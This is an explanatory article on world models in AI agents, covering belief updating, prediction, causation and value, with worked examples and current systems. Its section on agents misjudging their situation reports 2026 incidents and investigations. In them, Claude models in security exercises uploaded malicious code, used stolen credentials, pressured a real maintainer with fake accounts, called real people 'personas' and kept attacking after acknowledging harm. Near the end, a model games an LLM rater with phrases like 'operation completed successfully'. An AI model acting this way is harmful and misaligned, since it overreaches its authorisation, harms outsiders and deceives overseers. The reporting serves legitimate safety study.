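# World Models in AI Agents: Observation, Prediction, Causation and Value, and How Each Part Fails

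## What a world model is and the parts it is made of

A world model is whatever an agent uses to represent its environment well enough to make predictions or decisions. An agent, in this literature, is any system that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a robot arm or a language model that operates a web browser. The world model may be a separate piece of software, or it may exist only implicitly in the weights of a neural network that was trained to act but not explicitly to predict.

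World models are useful mainly because they let an agent predict the result of an action without taking it. A robot can work out that a cup would tip over if pushed, for example, without pushing it. But the robot acts on its model's predictions, and the model can be wrong about where the cup is, how cups fall, what a push would do, or whether a spill matters.

### The agent and its environment

Most technical writing on world models starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical description of an agent that must act without seeing everything. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces it to work by Åström in 1965. The classic paper in artificial intelligence is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which took its techniques from operations research. The framework suits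 medical decisions well, and *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a handbook chapter, lists treatment planning as an application. One example is a program that must decide, for each patient with a certain illness, whether to give a drug.

The *state*, s, is how the environment actually is: here, whether the patient's illness is severe or mild. The program cannot see this. It receives an *observation*, o, which is a partial or noisy reading of the state, such as a test result. It then chooses an *action*, a: give the drug or withhold it. The environment moves to a new state, in which the patient has or has not recovered, and the program collects a *reward*, r, a number that scores the step. Two probability distributions govern all this (the upright bar means "given"):

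- The transition distribution, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), is the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- The observation distribution, p(oₜ | sₜ), is the chance of each reading, given the state.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier states or actions.

Because the state is hidden, the agent must choose actions based on its history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has observed and done. A *policy* is a rule that maps the agent's knowledge and task to an action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …]. Many versions of this objective multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less. Zhu points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that history can help even an agent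 that sees the physical state perfectly, because past transitions reveal how an unfamiliar environment behaves.

Histories keep growing, so it is useful to summarize them. A *belief state* is the agent's probability distribution over possible present states, given everything it has observed and done. For the drug program, the belief state is a single number, the probability that this patient is severely ill.

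The two distributions in the POMDP belong to the environment, and the agent need not know them. An agent that does not know them must use its own estimates, and those estimates, explicit or not, make up most of its world model. Zhu takes the reward as given but acknowledges that designing a suitable one is an important engineering problem.

### What people mean by the term

In model-based reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward with the help of a model, "world model" often has a tight meaning. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give it as a learned transition function together with a predictor of reward. Outside that field the term covers a good deal more. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count six different objects that go by the name:

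- environment models that take the agent's actions as an input
- models that imagine futures in a latent state, which is a compressed internal code for the state that the system learns from data
- predictors of future video
- neural simulators that a user or a program can interact with
- networks that predict future latent codes without drawing any picture
- generators of synthetic training data

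Some writers use the term even more broadly. Zhu observes that even a policy can count as containing an implicit model of the world, and defines a world model as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Others use the term more narrowly. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves it for systems whose predictions serve control, planning, simulation, evaluation or data production, which excludes systems that only generate plausible future video. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and proposes defining it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built under limited computing resources.

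The Shanghai team also discusses how Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for work on machine vision, sorts world models into renderers that produce pixels, simulators that predict state transitions, and planners that propose actions. The team finds these categories useful but incomplete. One internal representation could yield pixels, states or actions on request, so a list of outputs does not specify what the representation is or how to build it. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, disputes the value of reconstructing pixels, arguing that it uses a model's capacity on irrelevant detail.

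These disagreements are partly about the meaning of a word, but they have practical consequences. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, note that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher judges it by whether an agent does better at a task. Both can report progress, but their results can't be compared. Yu and colleagues document that papers repeatedly use evidence of good video to support claims about good decisions. A system that generates convincing footage of a robot pouring tea may have learned how such footage usually continues, but still wrongly predict what happens if the robot lets go of the pot halfway.

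The broad sense of the term is more useful for studying errors. An agent that misjudges how likely severe illness is will make the same mistakes in treating patients whether that estimate is stored in a labelled module or somewhere in the weights of its policy. However, the broad sense excludes very little, and something can count as a world model in this sense whatever its quality.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people and animals think using a "small-scale model" in the head, which covers both the outside world and their own possible actions. Such a model lets them compare options without acting on them and prepare for a danger before meeting it. The model need not look like its object. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations to reproduce the rise and fall of the tide. He added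 that any such model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. In artificial intelligence, the phrase "world model" was in use by 1970, when Nilsson and Fikes described the planning program *STRIPS* (1970), but it then meant a set of logical statements about a single state, such as where the robot and the boxes were. Separate "operators" described the effects of actions, each with a list of statements to add and a list to delete. Around 1990, neural-network researchers shifted the emphasis to prediction. Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, trained a "model network" to predict an agent's next inputs, including signals of pain and pleasure. Thrun and Moeller (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, planned actions through a chain of learned models. In the same years, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture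 combined real experience, model learning, planning and action in one loop. The term became popular again with *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber used a learned model to drive a simulated car from raw pixels. For a second game, they trained a policy entirely inside the model's predictions before transferring it to the actual game.

### Four questions

An agent that chooses by looking ahead has to settle four things.

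1. What is the case? The *observational* component turns the history into a belief about the present state.
2. What comes next? The *predictive* component carries that belief forward in time.
3. What would follow if I did this? The *causal* component gives the result of an action that the agent itself brings about.
4. How good is that? The *value* component scores the predicted results.

This division is not a standard taxonomy, and other authors divide the subject differently. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), for instance, uses observation, state and dynamics. It includes the effects of actions in the dynamics and has no separate category for value. Causation is worth separating from prediction because an agent can predict accurately and still be wrong about what its own actions will do. For example, an agent could correctly predict storms from a falling barometer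 but wrongly expect that pushing the needle up would improve the weather.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl drew this distinction in general form. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) calls his scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. Its three layers are seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x), the chance of y among cases where x holds. The observational and predictive questions both belong there, since inferring illness from a test and forecasting recovery from illness both use this kind of probability. The causal question belongs to doing, which concerns P(y | do(x)), the chance of y when someone sets x from outside. Setting x in this way is called an *intervention*. Imagining concerns *counterfactuals*, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.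 The list of four questions leaves counterfactuals out because a choice about the next patient does not depend on the answer. Pearl's scheme deals with what happens and not with how much it matters, so it has no layer for value.

In a POMDP, the transition distribution describes the effects of intervening, because the agent sets the action. A model trained on records of other people's actions may not capture those effects. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution of futures given a history and do(actions), where the actions are set by intervention, from the distribution given the history alone. They hold that decisions need the first.

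Real systems have modules that correspond to some of the four questions. An *encoder* is a network that turns observations into a latent state. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the present state and an action. A *reward head*, a small output network on top of the latent state, predicts the score of a single step. A *value head* estimates the total reward still to come, which is the quantity a *value function* gives. A *planner* can feed the dynamics model its own predictions to produce a *rollout*, an imagined sequence of future states, and pick the action whose rollouts score best.

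That list has no separate module for causation. The dynamics model, which takes the action as one of its inputs, has to predict the action's effect. Whether it does so correctly depends on where its training data came from, so an engineer cannot tell by inspecting the architecture.

Some systems also divide the work among their modules differently. In Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing test, the encoder and the dynamics model had no information about reward, and a separate controller with only 867 parameters handled everything to do with value. Schmidhuber's 1990 network instead predicted pain along with everything else. Changing the training target made the same output units estimate the discounted sum of all future pain, which turned a reward predictor into a value function. Zhu makes the general point with probabilities. A policy predicts the action from the context, a forward model predicts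 what follows an action, and an inverse model predicts which action led to an observed change. All of these are conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and future observations, and a single network can learn several of them at once. The four components are best thought of as jobs rather than as particular networks or pieces of hardware.

### A decision worked through

The drug program illustrates the four jobs. Suppose 20% of patients with the illness have severe cases and the rest have mild ones. A test detects 80% of severe cases and wrongly flags 5% of mild ones as severe. A recovery is worth 100 points, and the drug's side effects subtract 10.

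| Illness | Recovery without the drug | Recovery with the drug | Net gain from treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30% | 50% | 20 − 10 = +10 |
| Mild | 90% | 95% | 5 − 10 = −5 |

The recovery rates describe what happens when somebody gives or withholds the drug, for any patient of that severity. Frequencies in hospital records could differ from these rates.

Write b for the probability that a patient is severely ill. Treating then brings an expected net gain of

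10b − 5(1 − b) = 15b − 5,

which is positive when b exceeds one third. Before any test b is 20%, the gain is −2, and the program should withhold the drug.

Suppose a thousand patients take the test. It flags 160 of the 200 severe cases and 40 of the 800 mild ones. Of the 200 patients who test positive, 160 are severe, so b is 80% after a positive result. Of the 800 who test negative, 40 are severe, so b is 5% after a negative result.

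The program uses all four components to decide whether to treat a patient who tests positive. The patient has an 80% chance of being severely ill. Patients with a positive test recover 42% of the time without the drug (0.8 × 30% plus 0.2 × 90%) and would recover 59% of the time with it. Subtracting 10 points for side effects from the 17-point gain in recovery leaves a net gain of 7, so the program should treat. Patients with a negative test recover 87% of the time without the drug and would recover 92.75% of the time with it. The drug still improves their recovery rate by 5.75 points, but subtracting 10 for side effects leaves a net loss of 4.25.

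The best policy is to treat only patients who test positive. It scores 1.4 points per patient more than treating nobody, because a fifth of patients gain 7 points each. Treating everybody scores 2 points per patient less than treating nobody. Without the test, an agent could do no better than treat nobody, so the test is worth 1.4 points per patient.

The decision depends on the probability of each state, not just on which state is likelier. A patient with a 40% chance of severe illness probably has a mild case, but treating that patient still gains a point. The drug problem therefore differs from problems in which an agent can safely act as if its best estimate were true. Zhu describes the textbook case of such a problem, a system with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where engineers can design the state estimator and the controller separately and the combination is still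 optimal.

### One mistake at a time

Each component can spoil the choice while the other three stay correct.

An error in the observational component alone can make the program choose the wrong action. Suppose its designers set it up at a clinic where only 2% of patients are severe cases, and nobody updated that figure when the program moved to another clinic. After a positive test, it now puts the probability of a severe case at about 25% instead of 80%. That is below the one-third threshold for giving the drug, so the program withholds it and forgoes 7 points for every patient who tests positive, even though it has the right figures for the test's accuracy, the drug's effects and the value of recovery.

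The predictive component could be wrong about how the illness progresses without treatment. Suppose the program expects 45% of severe patients to recover without the drug, when only 30% do. It estimates the drug's benefit by subtracting this forecast from its forecast with treatment, so the error carries over in full, and the drug appears to add only 5 percentage points even for these patients. The harm from side effects outweighs a benefit that small, so the program never treats anyone.

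A model can forecast very well and still be wrong about causes. Suppose doctors at the hospital had given the drug mainly to the sickest patients, so that treated patients in the records recover no more often than untreated ones. A program that estimates the drug's effect by comparing these recovery rates scores treatment at −10 or worse and withholds it from everyone. The same program may still predict very well which patients will recover under their doctors' usual practice.

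An error in the value component has the opposite effect. A program that counts recoveries but ignores side effects will treat every patient, because the drug raises the chance of recovery in both groups. This loses 4.25 points on each patient with a negative test and leaves the average patient 3.4 points worse off than the right policy would.

Whether the mistake is observational, predictive or causal, no patient gets the drug, so someone who saw only the program's choices couldn't tell which mistake it had made. The remedies have little in common. One program needs the local share of severe cases, another needs better data on untreated patients, and the program that misread the hospital's records may need a randomised trial.

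## The observational component: working out the present state

The drug program that kept another clinic's figure for severe cases misjudged the patient's present state before it predicted anything. Engineers call judging the present state *state estimation*, or filtering. An agent usually has to keep revising its belief state, because new readings arrive and the state itself changes.

### Updating a belief

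The exact method has two steps. Write bₜ(s) for the probability that the agent gives to state s at time t. After taking action aₜ, the agent first predicts where each possible state would lead, and weights each result by how likely that state was:

b̂ₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ p(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

It then corrects this prediction with the new observation, multiplying the probability of each state by the chance of such a reading in that state:

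bₜ₊₁(s′) = p(oₜ₊₁ | s′) b̂ₜ₊₁(s′) / p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The denominator is the overall chance of the reading, summed over all states. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. This second step is Bayes' rule. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the new observation, so the agent can discard the rest of its history.

Suppose the drug program can test each patient twice on the same day, so that the illness has no time to change. A positive result is 16 times as likely in a severe case as in a mild one (80% against 5%), so each positive multiplies the odds of severe illness by 16. The odds start at 1 to 4, rise to 4 to 1 after one positive, and reach 64 to 1 after two.

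| Results of the two tests | Patients per 1,000 | Severe cases among them | Probability of severe illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 130 | 128 | 98.5% |
| One positive, one negative | 140 | 64 | 45.7% |
| Both negative | 730 | 8 | 1.1% |

A more precise belief does not always improve the decision. Even when the results conflict, the probability stays above the one-third threshold for treating, so a patient whose first test was positive should get the drug whatever the second test shows. Retesting improves the decision only for patients who first test negative. It identifies 70 of them per thousand who should get the drug after all, which adds 0.13 points per patient.

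The prediction step matters if the second test comes a week later. Suppose a fifth of severe cases turn mild in that time and no mild case turns severe. Just before the second test, a patient who tested positive then has a 64% probability of being a severe case, instead of 80%. A negative result lowers that to 27%, and the program should withhold the drug.

These calculations assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same blood sample, and something in the sample causes the error, the second result may only repeat the first. In that case, a program that treats the two as independent will report 98.5% when the right figure is still 80%.

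For continuous quantities such as position, the standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It stores a best estimate and a variance, and moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards each new reading. K is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the sensor's variances. If a robot predicts that it is 10 metres from a door, with variance 4, and a sensor with variance 1 reads 12 metres, then K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 11.6 metres. The new variance is 0.8, lower than the prediction's or the sensor's.

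### Learned states

Exact updating requires the agent to know both distributions and to sum over every state. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a room make more than a billion possible states, and nobody can write down the probability of every camera image in each of them. Learned systems therefore replace the belief with a latent state, a code that a network computes from the history. Zhu writes this as zₜ = φ(hₜ). Many systems compute it recursively, as zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). This has the same inputs as the belief update, but f is learned and need not follow Bayes' rule. Others use a transformer, which keeps recent observations in memory and attends to them at each step.

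Some designs keep the two steps explicit. The network in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) estimates the latent state once before it receives the next image and again afterwards. Training reduces the difference between the two estimates, which teaches the network to predict.

A latent state is *sufficient* if nothing else in the history would improve prediction. In symbols, for every action,

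p(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | zₜ, aₜ) = p(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

If the agent can also compute the next latent state from the present one, the action and the new observation, the same holds for every later step. An exact belief state is sufficient, and the whole history is trivially sufficient. Engineers can test a latent state by training a second predictor that takes both the history and the latent state as input. If it predicts better than the one using the latent state alone, the latent state has lost useful information from the history.

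A code can be good enough for the current decision without being sufficient. Suppose the drug program stored only "treat" or "withhold". It would record "withhold" for both a patient with one negative test and a patient with two. But after a further positive result, the first patient has a 46% chance of severe illness and should get the drug, while the second has a 15% chance and should not.

### States that look alike

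Two corridors in a hotel may look identical to a robot that has to turn left in one and right in the other. Roboticists call this *perceptual aliasing*. In the belief update, the image is equally likely in both states, so the correction does not change their relative odds. A policy that uses only the current image must do the same thing in both corridors and will be wrong in one of them.

When two corridors look the same, a robot can use memory to tell them apart if it took a different route to each. Otherwise, it has to look for a difference, such as a room number. An encoder that gives both corridors the same code also makes prediction worse, because the dynamics model can then only learn a mixture of what lies beyond each. Software agents face a similar problem when the test copy of a database and the live one show the same screen, since deleting a record is harmless in the test copy but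 serious in the live one.

### What encoders lose

Designers often train an encoder by having a second network rebuild the image from the encoder's output, then scoring the rebuilt image pixel by pixel. The score depends on area and contrast. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, a ball that covers four pixels takes up a tenth of one percent of the area. Leaving it out may therefore add less error than getting the background shade slightly wrong, even in a ball game, where the ball may be the only thing that matters.

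In their 2018 experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber found that their encoder reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the walls of one game but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered in a car-racing game. They suggested training the encoder together with a model that predicts reward, but noted that an encoder that keeps only what one task needs may be of little use for another.

The other response, LeCun's, is to have the network predict its own future codes instead of pixels. The training error is then the squared distance between the predicted code and the actual one, ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖², where g is the predictor. The encoder no longer needs to store details such as wallpaper to reduce this error. But the error is also zero if the encoder gives every observation the same code and the predictor always outputs that code, in which case the latent state contains no information. This is called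 *representation collapse*. In a milder form, the codes vary, but only along a few of the available dimensions.

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2021) shows how easily collapse can happen. Chen and He trained a network to match the codes of two altered versions of the same photograph, holding one code fixed as a target so that only the other could move towards it. With this rule, a classifier using the codes correctly identified about 68% of test images. When they removed the rule, the training error fell to its minimum, but the classifier did no better than guessing among a thousand categories.

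Several other methods work. One takes the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which makes collapse less likely in practice, although a constant code would still score perfectly. Contrastive training penalises the network for giving different observations similar codes. Another method penalises any dimension of the code that varies too little across the data, which directly rules out a constant code. Designers can also require the code to predict something outside itself, such as reward, but this protects only the information that reward depends on. In all these systems, a low training error is poor evidence of a good state, because collapse produces the lowest error.

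### Unfamiliar scenes and bad sensors

Belief updating has no built-in way to represent the possibility that every listed state is wrong. A state that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because the update only multiplies existing probabilities. Suppose a blood reading turns up in one severe case in 1,000 and one mild case in 100,000. The update raises the chance of severe illness from 20% to 96%. But the reading should almost never occur in either group, so the patient may well have a different disease. The sign of this is the reading's overall probability, the denominator in the update, which is only about 1 in 5,000. An agent that keeps only the final probabilities loses that information. A neural classifier whose outputs must add up to one has the same weakness, even if it is well calibrated on familiar scenes (its stated probabilities match how often it is right).

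In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier track to predict where she was going, although that track might have made up for the wrong label.

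Broken sensors can mislead an agent because its observation distribution normally describes working sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor overstated the angle between the wing and the oncoming air by about 21 degrees. The flight-control software relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

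The remedy, in principle, is to include the sensor's condition in the state. Suppose 2% of the kits for the drug program's test are faulty and always give a positive result. One positive then raises the chance of severe illness to 74%. Ten positives in a row from the same kit raise it only to 61%. A working kit would probably have missed a severe case at least once in ten tests, so the kit is now about as likely to be faulty as not. A program that assumes every kit works would be almost certain after ten positives that the illness was severe.

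Someone may also manipulate the readings on purpose, in which case the errors will not be random. The agent itself can do this if its reward depends on what its sensors show.

### Agents that misjudge their own situation

An agent built on a language model has to estimate facts about its own situation, such as whether the computers it can reach belong to anyone and what its operators have authorised. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models got such facts wrong while attacking real systems.

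*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents that happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The evaluators told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

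Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The evidence was therefore less ambiguous than the robot's in the identical corridors, because the same model could interpret it correctly without seeing the task or the earlier reasoning.

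The model's answers also changed during the task. When the researchers stopped the transcript shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to the upload and asked about real-world effects, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged them. By the time it published the package, almost none did, though it had received no evidence to justify the change.

Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and concluded it was a sealed replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the exercise's network and had almost the same name as the fictional target. Opus 4.7 was wrong about permission, which is as much a part of the present state as whether a website is real.

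The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026, during testing in which it had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

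The model had called the people it targeted "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons it gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and found that many did not support that conclusion. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants, a kind of file that human programmers commonly include. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026, which was the current year. Every invalid reason they found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

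### Was belief or value at fault?

A single attack cannot show whether an agent underestimated the chance that its target was real or gave too little weight to harming a real person. Suppose an agent attacks whenever the gain from finishing its task exceeds qH, where q is its estimate of the probability that the target is real and H is the weight it gives to harming a real person. An agent whose q is too low will behave the same way as one whose H is too small. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change q and hold everything else fixed.

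Järviniemi and colleagues came close to doing that. Long-running agents work from summaries of their earlier activity, and the researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before submitting the malicious code. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. The model then resumed its task in a simulator with no outside connection. After about four additions, it usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

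Anthropic found a similar gap in its own incident. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time.

If a false belief fully explained the attacks, these corrections should have reduced them. But complete indifference to harm does not fit the results either. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The line stated a fact and gave no instruction, so belief had some influence once the fact was too explicit for the model to dispute. In AISI's replay, a section telling the model not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 runs in 25, but that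 result reflects obedience and gives little evidence about belief.

Both investigations favour the explanation that the two components are entangled, and that the goal of finishing the task distorts how the model interprets the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They note that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability does not explain the invalid reasons. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a task continue, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this. Anthropic had access and did not find a definite cause.

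Mythos 5's tendency to continue what it was already doing probably contributed too. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The replays start in the middle of an attack, so they may overstate how readily the model would begin one.

The value component was more to blame for Mythos 5's behavior than the model's talk of simulations suggests. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% probability that its target was real, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was proceeding anyway. A 5% chance of attacking a stranger is reason enough to stop and check, but Anthropic found that the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

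Belief seems to have mattered more for the other two models. The research model had eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped. In replays from that moment, it backed off only 5.5% of the time, but it always backed off when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real and ignored further evidence of this. When a notice said that access was not permitted, it acted against the target about 23% of the time, down from 69%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages.

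All of this assumes that a model's statements are a guide to its beliefs, which is doubtful. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It withdrew that claim in September because the claim relied too heavily on the model's own words. Mythos 5 may also answer direct questions using a different process from the one that selects its next action. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

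The same difficulty applies to the encouraging results from later models. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. They may have behaved better because of better values or because of a more accurate belief about where they were.

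## The predictive component: working out what comes next

Before the second test, the drug program's belief update used a prediction step to carry its belief forward by one week. A planner repeats that step many times with no new observations in between, because it has to predict where a plan would lead before anyone carries it out.

### Training and rolling out

Engineers usually train a dynamics model on recorded sequences of observations and actions. The model receives the history so far and the next action, and predicts what happens next. A *loss function* measures how far the prediction is from what happened, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. In the simplest scheme, called *teacher forcing*, every prediction starts from the real history, even if the model got the previous step wrong.

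Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn only what usually follows what, from models that take the action as an input. A planner needs the second kind, because a passive model gives the same forecast for every plan.

In a rollout, the model instead uses each prediction as the input to the next. It computes ẑ₁ = f(z₀, a₀), then ẑ₂ = f(ẑ₁, a₁), and so on, where the hat marks a prediction. Chu and colleagues treat one-step prediction and multi-step simulation as separate levels of capability, and a model can be good at the first but poor at the second.

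Current designs differ mainly in what they predict, and the loss differs with it.

| Design | What the model predicts | What the loss penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The next frames | Differences between generated and real frames |
| Latent state with reconstruction | The next latent state, which a decoder can turn into an image | Errors in the latent state and in the rebuilt image |
| Latent state without reconstruction | The next latent state only | Distance between the predicted and actual codes, plus a term against collapse |
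| Text | The next output of a program or website | Giving a low probability to the words that actually appeared |

### Predicting video

Many video generators train by *flow matching*. The trainer mixes a real clip x with random noise n in proportion τ to get τx + (1 − τ)n, and the network predicts the direction from the noise to the clip, x − n. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and changes it in small steps along the predicted direction until the picture is clear.

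Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known video models that a user can control. Bruce and colleagues introduced the first in *Genie* (2024) and trained it on footage of platform games, with no record of which buttons the players pressed. One network inferred one of eight action codes from each change between frames. The dynamics model then used that code and the earlier frames to predict the next frame's tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of image patches.

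Genie 3, from 2025, generates 24 frames a second, basing each on up to a minute of earlier frames, and its worlds stay consistent for several minutes, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Genie 4, the newest version, released in October 2026, adds sound and lets users change the weather or add characters while the simulation runs. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, it supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, objects and details can drift as a simulation goes on, and interactions among several independent agents remain hard to model.

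A video model can learn from almost any footage, and people can check its predictions by eye. But it has to generate every leaf and shadow, which takes computing time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning each robot action took about four minutes with a model that generates pixels and about 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts only latent states.

### Predicting latent states with reconstruction

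Danijar Hafner and colleagues began the Dreamer line in 2020, building on their 2019 network for planning from pixels. The first three versions were trained on the sum of three errors: the decoder's error in rebuilding the image from the latent state, the model's error in predicting the reward, and the difference between the model's estimates of the latent state before and after receiving the image. The agent practises on rollouts of predicted latent states, which require no images, so the decoder is needed only to train the model or to show a person what it predicts.

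Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learns encoding and prediction in separate stages. Engineers first train an encoder and decoder by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in. They then freeze the encoder and train a transformer to predict its codes, using a fast variant of flow matching. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play, without practising in the game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

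### Predicting latent states without reconstruction

LeCun's approach, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), drops the decoder from the training objective. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) directly compares two models trained to steer a point around a plane. The models used the same predictive network and differed only in whether they predicted the future input or its latent code. The latent version held up better as unpredictable noise increased and the task grew longer, with the widest gap at 25 planning steps.

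*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several such models. The lowest level predicts one short step ahead. Each higher level computes its own latent space from the codes of the level below and, in the main experiments, predicts twice as far ahead. The loss at each level is the usual squared distance between the predicted and actual codes, plus a penalty called SIGReg, which prevents total collapse by pushing the codes towards an even, bell-shaped spread.

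To plan, the top level searches for a series of coarse actions whose predicted end state is close to the code of a goal image. The first predicted state in that series becomes a target for the level below, which searches for finer actions to reach it. The lowest level outputs the robot's movements.

On a simulated task in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, the single-level model succeeded 18% of the time and a three-level one 73%. Two control experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that the gain depended on both the subgoals and the separate latent spaces. A version that planned at several timescales in one latent space reached a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate. When the lowest level planned alone, using the top level's latent space to measure distance from the goal, the robot succeeded only 22% of the time.

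The higher levels helped partly because they dropped most of the information about the robot's legs. In the maze, the legs swing much faster than the body moves, and their position many steps ahead is hard to predict. The higher levels kept the robot's location, which the goal depends on.

But the same pressure to keep whatever is predictable can make the encoder discard information the planner needs. When the researchers trained on videos of real robot arms in many different rooms, the most predictable part of each video was the room. The encoder stored the room and discarded the arm, and the plans were useless even with SIGReg in place. The researchers fixed this by adding a network trained to infer the arm's action from the codes before and after it. They tested the repaired version only by comparing its plans with recorded human demonstrations, and have not yet used it to control a physical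 arm. The three-level model also did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to give many training examples at the longer timescale.

### Predicting text

For an agent that works with software, the next observation is often text, such as the output of a command. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes a language model trained to predict that output. For example, given an agent's actions so far and a Python script to run, it can write the out-of-memory error that the script would produce. The model covers seven settings, including command lines, web search, code repositories and Android apps, and represents screens as structured text instead of images.

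Training used more than 10 million recorded interactions. The basic loss was the usual one for language models, the sum of −log p over the words that actually appeared, where p is the probability the model gave to each. The team left out most of the loss on responses that only repeated the request, since a model learns little about the environment from them. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that another language model rated highly. The model being trained learned to raise its ratings by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions. The team countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks of correctness.

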